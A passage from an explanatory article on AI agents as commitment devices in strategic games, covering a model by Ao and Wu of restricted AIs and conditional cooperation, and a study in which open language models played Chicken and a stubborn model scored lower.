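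The result depends on how visible and how strict the restriction is. If people see the other person's AI only half the time, adoption stops sooner, when the share of conditional cooperators falls to one-third. If the restriction fails one time in ten, adoption lasts slightly longer, until that share falls to about 15.5 percent, because users can occasionally defect against someone who trusted them. If people can also refuse to play after seeing the other's AI, then in one equilibrium everyone chooses the restricted AI, refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, and earns 3. In other equilibria, selfish people still do better.

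The restricted AI in this model doesn't need to look ahead, because its user makes the commitment and collects the benefit. But the model contains no data on real users, and people can't yet easily see the restrictions on each other's agents. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard under which an agent publishes a card describing its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do. Operators can also adjust many of the limits on current AI models, and a counterpart has little reason to rely on a limit that the operator could quickly lift.

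#### Choosing a model for its temperament

An operator could also commit by choosing a model with a known tendency. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models against one another in five games, including Chicken. Each pair played 300 separate single rounds. IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model went straight in 96 percent of its Chicken rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did.

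The stubborn version did worse in Chicken, scoring 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the two that always swerved scored 87.5 and 87.3. No player could see which model it faced, and each model saw only the current round, so opponents could not learn that the model was stubborn and swerve in response. The result therefore shows that stubbornness lowered the score when rivals didn't know about it, but doesn't test whether it would help if they did.

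Mammadli and colleagues also tested programs that choose a model for each round based on past results. The best of these learned only from scores, and it did worse than the best single model. Such a program would make a poor commitment even if rivals could see every choice, because a rival who faces a stubborn model in one round may face a compliant one in the next.
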